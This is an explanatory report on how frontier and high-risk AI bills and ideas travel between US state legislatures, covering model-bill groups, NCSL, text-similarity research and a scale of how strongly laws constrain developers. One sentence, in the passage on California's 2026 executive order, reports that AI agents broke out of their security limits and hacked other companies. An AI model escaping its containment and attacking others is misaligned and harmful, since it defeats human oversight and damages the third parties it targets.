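# How Legislator Networks and Model-Bill Organizations Carry AI Policy Between US States

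## What frontier AI laws require and how bill text travels

In the United States, state legislatures make most of the binding rules on artificial intelligence. Congress has passed narrow statutes, such as the 2025 TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images shared without consent, but no general AI law. Fifty legislatures therefore work on the same problems at roughly the same time, and their members borrow bill text and policy ideas. One legislator may introduce California's text nearly word for word, while another may start from a model bill, which an organization writes so that legislators in many states can introduce it with little change. The organizations and networks that pass text and ideas between states matter for the most powerful AI models because California, New York and Illinois now have laws on those models, and legislators elsewhere are deciding what to copy. Copying can spread a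 demanding law quickly, but it can also lead many states to adopt a mild one.

### Frontier AI laws and high-risk AI laws

Frontier models are the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually define them by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, found that the California and New York bills of that year used the same threshold of more than 10^26 operations, along with tests based on cost.

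A frontier AI law places duties on developers of frontier models because of the catastrophic harm the models might cause. The usual example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). Among other things, it requires developers to publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law sets a high threshold for catastrophe, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The duties are fairly modest. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of the statute requires what the major companies already claim to do. The main change for those companies is that they can no longer stop at will.

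High-risk AI laws, by contrast, cover AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, and aim mainly at discrimination. Colorado passed the first broad one in 2024, with a duty of care, risk management programs and impact assessments, but it never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, which relies on notice and disclosure instead, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. Engine adds that the obligations are moving into narrower rules for particular uses, which vary by state and industry. The older approach still has support in New York, where the Senate passed a bill resembling Colorado's 2024 law in the same session.

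In practice, high-risk AI laws apply to the many employers, banks and landlords that use AI systems, while frontier AI laws apply to a few developers, regardless of what their customers do with the models.

### The path of a state bill

A bill begins with a sponsor, a legislator who agrees to put their name on it. The sponsor may bring the legislature's drafting office only an idea, or a finished draft from an advocacy group, a company or a colleague in another state. Outside text enters most easily at this stage. It is also least visible here, because most states do not require sponsors to disclose who wrote the first draft. The drafting office's lawyers then put the text into the state's statutory form. They can look up how other states have worded the same provision, so borrowing also happens without a lobbyist's involvement.

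A committee then hears witnesses, and its members offer amendments, some of which interested groups have drafted. Amendments can substantially change a bill. Gluck and colleagues report that Connecticut's SB 2 started 2025 as a broad framework for high-risk AI, but the version that passed the state Senate was mostly about transparency. It did not become law. After a floor vote, a bill goes through much the same steps in the other chamber, except in Nebraska, which has only one.

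Governors can shape a bill's text as well as sign or veto it. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, describes how New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, on condition that a later bill, called a chapter amendment in New York, would make it nearly identical to California's. California's text thus entered the law after both of New York's chambers had voted. Governors can also commission text. In Colorado, Governor Polis convened a panel on the state's high-risk AI law. The panel published recommended legislation in March 2026, according to *Weekly Updates* from MultiState, a government-relations firm that tracks state bills for clients. The legislature passed its rewrite of the law in May.

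Legislative calendars affect how bill text travels. In 2026 Utah's session closed on March 6 and Florida's on March 13, while California's ran to the end of August, according to JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). A Utah sponsor has weeks to produce a workable bill, so finished text from elsewhere is attractive. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Of the 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over and 21 required sponsors to reintroduce them, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*.

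According to the same page, under 15 percent of state bills across all subjects become law. So a copied bill on a legislature's website is evidence of little more than that a channel reached a sponsor.

### Whole bills, clauses and ideas

Legislators sometimes copy an entire bill from another state. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that Massachusetts' S. 2630 reproduces the text that California adopted. Copies like this are easy to spot by comparing the two texts.

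More often, legislators copy only part of a law. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) notes that Connecticut enacted just one provision from the California and New York laws, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, and left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. Legislators can also add clauses to the rules they borrow. In the 2026 sessions, bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah combined frontier rules from elsewhere with child-protection duties, such as publishing a child-safety plan.

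Definitions travel furthest between states. No state passed a law like Colorado's in 2025, yet Gluck and colleagues saw the influence of its terms "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" in Utah's SB 226 and Montana's SB 212. The Montana act is best known for its "right to compute", which bars the state from generally restricting AI without a compelling government interest. Vocabulary from one of the strictest state AI laws thus appeared in a statute that limits regulation, so shared wording is weak evidence of shared purpose.

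An idea can spread between states even when no bill text is copied. One example is the independent verification organization, a private expert body that a government licenses to assess AI models. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the concept, backed a California bill on it, SB 813, which stalled in 2025. Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman then told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) to expect a refined version in California and similar bills in two other states. California enacted SB 813 in September 2026. Virginia passed a law that only directs a legislative commission to study whether such a system is feasible. In June, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress proposed that a federal center do the licensing, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Because Fathom is the concept's chief promoter, its claims about its own influence deserve some skepticism, but the concept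 did appear in California, Virginia and Congress, in a different legal form each time.

Ideas from a failed bill can also return later. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and tougher frontier bill. The main frontier bills of 2025 left out its third-party audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their security limits and hacked other companies, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told officials to study outside verifiers inside the labs and a "kill switch" for frontier models. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described this as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. This kind of influence is the hardest to prove, because there are no matching sentences to compare and two governments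 can arrive at the same remedy independently.

### The channels

Several kinds of organization do most of the carrying:

- The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and staff of both parties in every state, tracks AI bills and gives people who work on them a place to meet.
- Multistate working groups bring together legislators who specialize in AI, to discuss bills and share drafts.
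- The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative legislators and private-sector members, publishes model bills, among them a Right to Compute Act.
- AI safety groups, nonprofits whose main worry is catastrophic harm, take proposals and expert witnesses to sponsors in several states.
- AI companies and their trade groups lobby for matching state laws, for milder ones, or for a single national rule.

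AI companies and trade groups sometimes disagree. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* urges more states to align on safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. OpenAI calls this plan, in which large states pass matching laws that add up to a national standard, "reverse federalism." OpenAI supported SB 813 and a companion bill on AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both as a California-only regime, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

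### A scale of strength

Frontier bills mix provisions that constrain developers to very different degrees. Ordering those provisions from weakest to strongest gives a rough strength scale.

| Level | Provision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Limits on the state's power to regulate | Montana's right to compute (2025) |
| 1 | A state AI office, or a sandbox where companies test products under relaxed rules | The sandbox in Connecticut's SB 5 (2026) |
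| 2 | Published safety frameworks | California's SB 53 (2025) |
| 3 | Incident reports and whistleblower protection | SB 53; Connecticut's SB 5, for whistleblowers only |
| 4 | Compliance audits | Illinois' SB 315 (2026) |
| 5 | Independent risk evaluations | California's recommendations of November 2026, not yet law |
| 6 | Release limits or liability | New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it; California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed |

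Levels 4 and 5, compliance audits and independent risk evaluations, both bring an outsider into the company. A compliance audit checks whether the developer follows the law and its own safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework can pass even if its model is dangerous. An independent risk evaluation assesses how dangerous the model is. California now has a law for each. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors and defines the audits it covers as checks on the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) explains that SB 813 has the state certify organizations that can test the frontier models themselves. But California does not yet require frontier developers to use these organizations, and Newsom's order, which came after SB 813 became law, still listed mandatory evaluations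 as something to study.

No state has enacted level 6 for frontier models. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it would have barred releases that posed certain risks, and the frontier bills of 2025 had all moved away from SB 1047's liability for developers. The top of the scale is now under discussion again. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A legislature would have to turn these proposals into a bill.

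The ordering is only rough, because how much a law constrains developers also depends on whom it covers, what the penalties are, who can enforce it and when its requirements begin. Coverage thresholds determine whether a duty applies to three companies or thirty. A level 2 law with wide coverage and large fines might well constrain developers more than a level 4 law that covers few of them. Only the attorney general can bring a case in California, New York and Illinois, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, whereas Oregon's 2026 chatbot law lets individuals sue. Illinois' audits do not begin until 2028. A bill can also pair a seemingly strong provision with one that weakens it. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let developers use a certified audit as a defense in civil lawsuits.

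### How many AI bills there are, and how few concern frontier models

States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by July 1, according to Brennen's count at New York University's Center on Technology Policy. That was slightly fewer than the 121 enacted by the same date in 2025, which ended with 159. The number of states enacting AI laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, and Brennen thinks federal efforts to preempt (override) state law may be part of the reason. California had also not finished its session by July 1. Its legislators considered 96 AI bills in 2026, and fewer than half passed both chambers.

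The number of AI bills introduced in states has grown much faster than the number enacted. MultiState counted fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 634 bills and 99 laws for 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025. For 2026, Engine reported more than 1,500 bills in 45 states by early summer. The most recent overview, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), is a December 1 release from a technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. It found AI bills in nearly every state that held a session.

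These totals depend heavily on which bills are counted. MultiState's totals include bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition, study panels and budget items. NCSL counted only bills aimed at the private sector and had 589 for 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum tracked 210 bills that year that were likely to affect how companies develop or use AI. The forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, from 14 states.

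By any of these counts, few state AI bills or laws concern frontier models. Of the bills Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, 2.9 percent concerned frontier and foundation models, while 11.7 percent concerned high-risk AI and automated decisions. Of the 144 laws MultiState counted from that year, 67 dealt with deepfakes and 28 placed specific duties on private developers or users of AI. Two were frontier AI laws, California's and New York's. In the first half of 2026, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots. Over the same months, Brennen found that one state, Illinois, was about to enact a full frontier AI law and another, Connecticut, had adopted a single clause. Illinois has since enacted its law, and California enacted two laws on verifiers and auditors in September.

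There are so few frontier AI laws that one governor's signature can change the pattern, and statistics on AI bills in general are of little use for understanding them. Researchers therefore have to trace the text of individual bills from one state to the next. More bills are coming in Texas, where legislators had filed over 30 on AI by November 20, 2026, for the session that opens in January, including proposals on safety oversight and on reporting incidents in which AI systems go rogue.

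## Why legislators copy bills: evidence from other policy areas

Political scientists and journalists have spent more than a decade measuring how much text state legislatures borrow on subjects from self-defense to insurance. Nobody appears to have done this for state AI bills yet, so the older research is the best guide to why legislators copy and how much a matching paragraph can prove about where a bill came from.

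### How an outside group fills the gap

*Whose Bills?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2016) describes how Gene Whisnant, who entered the Oregon House in 2003, used ALEC to make up for his limited pay and staff. The state paid its legislators about $22,000 a year, and his only staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week during the session. Joining ALEC for $50 a year gave him access to nearly a thousand model bills and to researchers who would help him argue for them. After a few annual meetings, he settled on budget reform and hosted a statehouse briefing where ALEC staff spoke to legislators, aides and local business leaders. He then introduced ALEC's text under his own name, and the legislature enacted several of its provisions.

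ALEC gave Whisnant the bill's text, which saved him from drafting it. It also gave him expertise. A sponsor has to answer colleagues' questions and find witnesses for the hearing, and ALEC offers research, talking points and people willing to testify.

The briefing also gave him political cover, because colleagues and local businesses had heard the arguments before he filed anything. In Colorado, state senator Jerry Sonnenberg introduced an ALEC model on asbestos lawsuits in 2017 and left it to "my experts" to explain. One of them, the lawyer Mark Behrens, co-chaired the ALEC task force on civil justice and had testified for the same model in at least 13 states. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), a joint investigation by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, describes the episode. Sonnenberg told its reporters he had not known that Behrens also worked for the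 US Chamber of Commerce.

A bill's label can also lead legislators to introduce it without hearing the case against it. Patrick Hope, who co-chaired Virginia's Progressive Caucus, said that even some caucus members introduced ALEC bills because someone had presented them as simply pro-business and nobody on staff had time to find out what the other side thought.

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Hertel-Fernandez argues more generally that legislators want to pass laws, but each law takes time, research and staff work. A group that provides this help for free on one kind of bill makes that kind easier to pursue than others. He borrows the idea from Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, who compared lobbying to a matching grant. In their account, lobbyists help legislators who already share their goals do more, and don't need to buy votes or convert opponents. If this is right,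 copying should be most common among sympathetic legislators who have little time, research support or staff.

Legislators who copy a bill can also copy its errors. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) reports that Missouri's governor once vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error lawmakers had pasted in from an ALEC model. Copied text can also be a poor fit for the state that adopts it. In Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022), Jansa linked copying to a drop of about 12 percent in the success of organ donor registration laws.

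### Who copies

Hertel-Fernandez tested his argument with a leaked ALEC scorecard from 1995. It listed 231 new laws that followed ALEC models, in every state except Kentucky, whose legislature did not meet that year. The median state enacted three. He compared the state totals with legislators' survey responses about how they spent their time. His statistical model predicts 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy and about two in the state where they spent the most. The model also predicts eight laws under the most conservative government and three under the most liberal.

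The two conditions also reinforced each other. Political scientists call a legislature "professional" if it has long sessions, ample staff and real salaries. In the most conservative state, the predicted number of ALEC laws was 11 higher with the least professional legislature than with the most professional one. In the most liberal state, it was only three higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

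Introductions followed a different pattern. Legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills in California that year and 37 in New York, among the highest totals in the country, yet both states were near the bottom for ALEC laws. A large legislature will usually have at least one member willing to introduce a model bill. Illinois, whose legislature is also fairly professional, was an exception, ranking near the top for both introductions and laws.

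The same result appears among individual legislators. In the ten states with usable records, 53 percent of legislators had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill, including about 36 percent of those who were not Republicans. Members with no committee leadership post, and so less staff, were predicted to draw 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for members with three or more posts. The gap was much wider among the most conservative members, at 35 percent compared with 10 percent. These members hold similar views, so a committee leadership post should make little difference if ALEC bills simply reflected what conservatives already wanted.

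The data are limited because they cover one year and ALEC compiled the scorecard itself, though Hertel-Fernandez looked up the laws in those ten states and found nearly all of them. Research by Mary Kroeger partly conflicts with Hertel-Fernandez's findings. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) reports that she found legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Both findings could be true, though nobody seems to have settled the question. Hertel-Fernandez measured the share of a legislator's bills that came from ALEC, and a busy senior member might introduce more ALEC bills in total while depending on them less.

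Hansen and colleagues looked at copying between states, whether or not an interest group had written the original. They collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, and scored each new law against every earlier state's law on the same subject. The score, called cosine similarity, treats a law as a list of word counts:

similarity(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

Aᵢ is the number of times word i appears in law A, and Bᵢ is the number of times it appears in law B. The result ranges from 0, when the laws have no words in common, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. Hansen and colleagues multiplied it by 100 and kept each law's highest score, assuming that the most similar earlier law was the most likely source.

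Professional legislatures copied less. The model predicts that a law from California, the most professional legislature, would score about 21 points lower on similarity than one from New Hampshire, the least. Staff budgets looked like a more important reason than session length or salaries, but the researchers call that result suggestive because it lost statistical significance in a version of the model with looser assumptions. Two other findings held up better. Laws were about nine points more similar when an organization had circulated a model bill, and they grew more alike as more states adopted the policy.

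*Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2021) extended the work to 18 policies and found that legislatures rewrote complex policies more than simple ones. Low-resource legislatures rewrote complex policies about as much as well-staffed legislatures did.

### Whose text they copy, and how often it becomes law

In *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks* (2015), Garrett and Jansa asked whether states copy from each other or from interest groups. They studied limits on insurance coverage for abortion and "stand your ground" self-defense laws, and linked each state's law to the earlier law or model bill it most resembled. The most central source in the insurance network was an interest group, Americans United for Life, and the most central source in the self-defense network was another, ALEC. Both policies had active model-bill campaigns,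 so the result may not apply where no group is circulating a model bill.

*Copy, Paste, Legislate* was much broader. The reporters compared nearly a million bills from 2010 to 2018 with more than 2,100 model bills gathered from groups' websites, news coverage and interviews. They found over 10,000 close copies. The largest supplier was the Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan body that provides state governments with research and policy guidance, followed by ALEC.

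State insurance regulators also spread model laws through their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Alexander, Grace and Luo traced 197 of these laws in *The market for model laws* and found that the association was at the center of the network through which the laws spread, and that its influence grew over time.

A longer series covers ALEC alone. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* (2015), Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. Hertel-Fernandez drew on this work in his book *State Capture*. In *The Lavatories of Democracy* (2019), a review of the book, Henry Farrell describes how the two scanned old bills in legislative libraries, then ran plagiarism-detection software on them.

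| Count | Models | Years | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Public Integrity and partners | All groups | 2010–2018 | over 10,000 | over 2,100 | about 21% |
| Center for Public Integrity and partners | Council of State Governments | 2010–2018 | over 4,300 | 950 | about 22% |
| Center for Public Integrity and partners | ALEC | 2010–2018 | nearly 2,900 | over 600 | 21% |
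| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | ALEC | 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | about 15% |

Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin may have found a lower rate partly because they also counted bills that shared a model's concepts but not its wording. Nonprofit Quarterly cited a smaller count, in which 12 of 132 ALEC bills, or 9 percent, became law.

None of these rates shows that model bills are more likely than other bills to pass. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin estimate that ALEC's proposals made up about 0.8 percent of all bills introduced and 0.7 percent of all bills enacted, so they passed about as often as other bills. A model-bill organization reliably gets its text introduced in many places at once, which leads to many laws even at ordinary passage rates.

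### Does copying favor business?

More than 4,000 of the copies in *Copy, Paste, Legislate* benefited industry, and industry and conservative groups had an even larger share of the copies that became law. But the same approach would work for anyone who supplied the same help. The Council of State Governments did as well as ALEC with a nonpartisan list, and some of the copied bills taxed sugary drinks or banned smoking at work.

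The advantage came largely from persistence. In an interview with Good Authority, Hertel-Fernandez said he had counted at least six attempts to build a liberal counterpart to ALEC. Donors were more interested in national politics, and when they did fund state groups, they often chose new ones that competed with the old ones. The groups that survived tended to work in states that were already progressive. His 1995 data therefore come from a period when ALEC had no real rival. They show that legislators who are short of help rely on whoever offers it, but they don't show what happens when two well-funded sides both offer help.

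ALEC was also most successful when it drew little public attention. It had turned Florida's 2005 self-defense law into a model bill. After the killing of Trayvon Martin in 2012, campaigners publicized which companies were ALEC members, and companies including Walmart, Coca-Cola and McDonald's left.

### What matching text can prove

The self-defense laws show how hard it is to tell who copied whom. Two ALEC members sponsored the Florida law with the National Rifle Association's backing, and ALEC's model followed months later. Oklahoma passed its version in 2011. Its similarity score is 0.948 with ALEC's model, according to Jansa and Garrett, and 0.88 with Florida's statute, according to Hansen and colleagues. These scores suggest that Oklahoma copied the model directly, though the two teams may have prepared the texts differently. Even so, a state legislature wrote the text first, and lobbyists,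 legislators and ALEC all helped spread it. Dates can rule out some routes but can't show which of several earlier copies a sponsor used.

Similarity scores also need a baseline, because laws on the same subject share vocabulary even when nobody has copied. The average across the 12 policies that Hansen and colleagues studied was about 63 out of 100, so Texas and Indiana's laws on safely giving up a newborn, which scored 71, were only about 8 points above average. A high score can also hide an important change. Oklahoma's law on deadly force scored 88 against Florida's, but it extended legal protection to people who use such force at work. In a frontier AI law, changing a single number, such as the computing threshold, could exempt most developers while barely changing the score.

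The algorithm behind *Copy, Paste, Legislate* looked for nearly identical text, so it missed bills that copied an idea in new words. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) outlines a newer method, in which an AI agent searches a database of bills by meaning and then runs similarity tests on what it finds. This would catch more paraphrases, but presumably also more bills whose drafters reached the same idea independently.

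Sponsors' own accounts are of limited help in explaining why they copy bills. Reporters for *Copy, Paste, Legislate* interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. About half knew they had used a model, while 20 did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the text. Five insisted that the bill was their own work, although several passages were nearly identical to a model. Some sponsors have reason to be vague about their sources. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator and later governor, recalled taking ALEC's ideas home to "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

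Some legislators sponsor copied bills without knowing it. Pennsylvania's Thomas Murt sponsored 72 copied bills, more than any other legislator in the country, but he was the main sponsor of only one. He signed on to the rest after reading short memos that did not include the bill's text or name its author. The state's nonpartisan drafting office also copies directly from model bills.

Influence is the hardest thing to establish. As Hertel-Fernandez points out in his dissertation, an organization has influenced a legislator only if the legislator would otherwise have acted differently, and nobody can observe that alternative. Michael Watson, a Mississippi senator, said he chose the issues first and then asked legislative attorneys to find wording from other states, in which case the copied text affected how his bills were worded but not which issues he chose.

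Membership raises the same difficulty. Every state legislator automatically belongs to the National Conference of State Legislatures, but ALEC members choose to join, so their voting records partly reflect the views that led them to do so. The same will be true of any network that legislators choose to join.

Researchers can build a strong case that a bill was copied by combining several kinds of evidence. A shared mistake is especially strong evidence, because two drafters are unlikely to cite the same wrong statute by chance. Emails, earlier drafts, witness lists and meeting dates can show that a sponsor had contact with a group before the bill appeared. The *Legislative Influence Detector*, a computer program, compared more than 500,000 state bills with 2,400 model texts to flag matches for people to investigate.

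### What these findings predict for AI bills

The closest work on AI concerns schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts the exact strings of five, eight and ten words that states' guidance documents share, and separately looks for sentences with nearly the same meaning. One example shows copying among West Virginia's guidance, Utah's guidance and a TeachAI template. The counts do not show who copied whom. State guidance may also be easier to copy than a bill because it does not have to get through committees, floor votes and a governor.

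If the older findings apply to AI, frontier AI bills should be copied whole mostly in states with short sessions and few staff. New York, whose legislature has no session limit, already looks like an exception, because its governor insisted on matching California. Massachusetts is also considering a copy of California's text. If Illinois turns out to have kept most of that text too, a shortage of staff cannot be the main reason frontier rules spread. Bargaining with governors, or pressure from companies for matching laws, would explain it better.

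Frontier bills are also technical, and Hansen and Jansa's results suggest that even small legislatures will rework complex text. Sponsors there might change thresholds, drop audits or copy only one clause, as Connecticut did with whistleblower protection. Comparing bills provision by provision should therefore reveal more than an overall similarity score.

Later laws should resemble each other more than early ones did. Because California's 2025 law was the first of its kind, other states would tend to require published safety frameworks and incident reports, at levels 2 and 3 of the strength scale. A state that wanted independent risk evaluations would have to write more of its own text or wait for a larger state to go first. Illinois' compliance audits are an early test, because they go beyond the California law and other states can now copy them.

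Based on this research, groups with long-standing ties to legislators should also get more of their text into bills than newcomers, especially with junior members. That should help ALEC in conservative states where legislators have few staff. Montana, which enacted a right to compute in 2025, was among the five states with the most ALEC laws in 1995. AI safety groups are newer, but they offer sponsors some of the same help. We cannot use the 1995 data to predict how ALEC will fare against them, because it had no comparable rival then. Heavy public attention to frontier AI should make it harder for any group to pass a bill that few people have read.

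Companies may also lobby states differently on AI. In the late 1990s Enron worked through ALEC to open state electricity markets, and 24 states adopted some form of deregulation. Enron could benefit from each win even if it lost in other states. An AI developer gains much less from favorable laws in several small states if it still has to follow California's rules for the same model. AI companies will therefore probably put most of their effort into the few large states that legislate first, and into Congress, which could override all the states.

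## The National Conference of State Legislatures

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) gives legislators some of the help that ALEC gave Gene Whisnant in Oregon, including research and expert testimony, but it rarely provides a model bill. Its main fight over AI has been in Washington, where it defends the states' power to legislate. Frontier models barely featured in its work until 2026.

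### Members, money and policy positions

NCSL dates from 1975. Besides the legislators, who all belong automatically, its members include the country's roughly 33,000 legislative staff.

According to NCSL's *2025 Annual Report*, state dues cover only part of NCSL's work. NCSL also raises money through the NCSL Foundation for State Legislatures, whose sponsors are corporations, unions and nonprofits. The Foundation had 307 sponsors in 2025, in four tiers priced from $10,000 to $50,000 or more, with 43 in the top tier. At those prices, the sponsors' fees would total at least $6.7 million. The Foundation put $3.4 million into NCSL's programs that fiscal year, including staff training, technical assistance and leadership courses.

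Sponsors also get to meet legislators. About 950 people from sponsoring organizations attended the 2025 Legislative Summit, NCSL's annual meeting, along with 1,599 legislators and 1,656 legislative staff.

NCSL's policy positions start in its 11 standing committees. A legislator or a committee proposes a text, and the committees discuss drafts in June and vote on them at the Summit. Texts that pass committee unanimously go on a consent calendar, while others go on a debate calendar. The full conference takes a final vote on the last day. In 2025 it adopted 22 policies across all subjects.

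MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* (2025) explains that these policies express the states' preferences on federal policy, and that NCSL does not intend them as model bills for legislators to introduce at home. ALEC writes its model policies for legislators to introduce. The Council of State Governments takes a middle course by publishing an annual volume of laws that at least one state has already adopted. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, a smaller group, writes model acts as ALEC does. In July 2025 it took up one that would require qualified people, not automated systems, to make every decision to deny an insurance claim.

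NCSL writes in its *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025) that it "rarely advocates for the consideration of legislation in state legislatures." It mentions exceptions for a crisis in the states and a serious threat of federal preemption.

### What legislators get on AI

NCSL has a database of AI bills, where a sponsor can look up what other states have introduced and enacted. Bills on frontier models are not easy to find by subject. In slides from September 2025, NCSL (2025) sorted that year's AI bills into 17 categories. Private-sector use was the largest, with 475 bills, followed by government use with 251 and criminal use with 195. The categories included housing, energy and use by courts, but not frontier models or catastrophic risk. A bill like California's SB 53 would presumably fall under a broad category such as private-sector use, along with bills on hiring software and chatbots.

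In August 2023, NCSL (2023) released *Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence: A Primer*. Three staff members wrote it with advice from a bipartisan group of 34 legislators. It summarized state and federal activity and described the benefits and risks of AI in areas such as hiring, criminal justice, finance and transportation. It also proposed wording for a legal definition of AI, an exception to NCSL's usual practice. The exception may be important because states borrow definitions more readily than other parts of AI bills.

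One of the legislators involved, Republican Senator Whitney Westerfield of Kentucky, expected the primer to guide policymakers as they started to think about AI. But he told Murakami (2023) that legislators were "rushing headlong into policymaking decisions about AI" and that they did not have to act quickly on the issue.

Later publications covered similar subjects. NCSL's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2024) opens with benefits, such as detecting Social Security fraud, then turns to consumer protection and bias. Two longer reports followed, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) and *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2025).

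NCSL staff also brief legislators directly. In 2025, across all subjects, they testified to state committees 23 times, completed 39 technical assistance projects and answered 2,505 research requests. A committee may first hear of an idea when an NCSL analyst describes what other states have done, even though the analyst is not endorsing it. In a survey after the 2025 Summit, 59 percent of legislators said they had discovered new ideas from other states' experiences.

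### The task force and its speakers

NCSL's most specialized forum is its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy, which was nearly ten years old in 2024. Tabin (2024) reports in *NCSL's AI Task Force Expands Its Reach and Scope* that more than 100 people, including private-sector members of the Foundation, attended its meeting at that year's Summit. The task force's priorities included children's safety on social media and AI in financial services.

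NCSL's (2025) agenda for the task force's meeting in Tampa on February 7 and 8, 2025, gives a fair idea of whom legislators hear from. The Foundation paid for the event. The first day was mostly about cybersecurity and defense, with speakers from the University of South Florida and the state's cybersecurity center, followed by a choice of touring the port or a medical simulation center. On the second morning, legislators heard from the association of state chief information officers, a Utah courts official and DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data from the internet. Then a public policy specialist from Adobe spoke about trust and transparency, and a solutions engineer from OpenAI led a session called "AI's Role in Shaping the Future," each for half an hour.

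No AI safety group, consumer organization or civil rights group was on the program. An earlier agenda, NCSL's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy*, lists Microsoft's director of US AI public policy and a Google session on building AI responsibly.

The companies probably gain influence at such a meeting less through any one talk than by getting to know legislators before a bill comes up. Still, legislators ran the Tampa meeting. Jacqui Irwin, a California Democrat, and Thomas Alexander, the Republican president of South Carolina's Senate, presided over the business session, held to review NCSL's AI issue briefs and plan the year's work. The moderators included Connecticut's James Maroney, who also leads a separate multistate group of AI legislators.

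The task force has also heard from nonprofits. Its website has slides from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, which are almost entirely about high-risk AI bills. They explain which decisions about people the bills cover, what developers and users of AI must do, and how Colorado's duty of care differs from a California proposal. The slides mention general-purpose models in only one line, in a list of topics that the full report would cover.

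### The fight over the federal moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill. NCSL (2025) opposed the ban in a May 14 letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, objecting that it would also nullify states' existing AI rules.

The House passed the ban, but it ran into Senate rules against unrelated provisions in budget bills. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to rework and soften it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then moved to strike it from the bill, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1 on July 1.

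In its annual report, NCSL counts this as a success for "NCSL and its members." It opposed the ban early and in public, but many others opposed it too. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) credits a rally against the measure by state lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties. Blackburn's stated reason was that the ban could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" before Congress had passed protections of its own. With so many opponents and such a lopsided vote, nobody can say whether NCSL changed the result.

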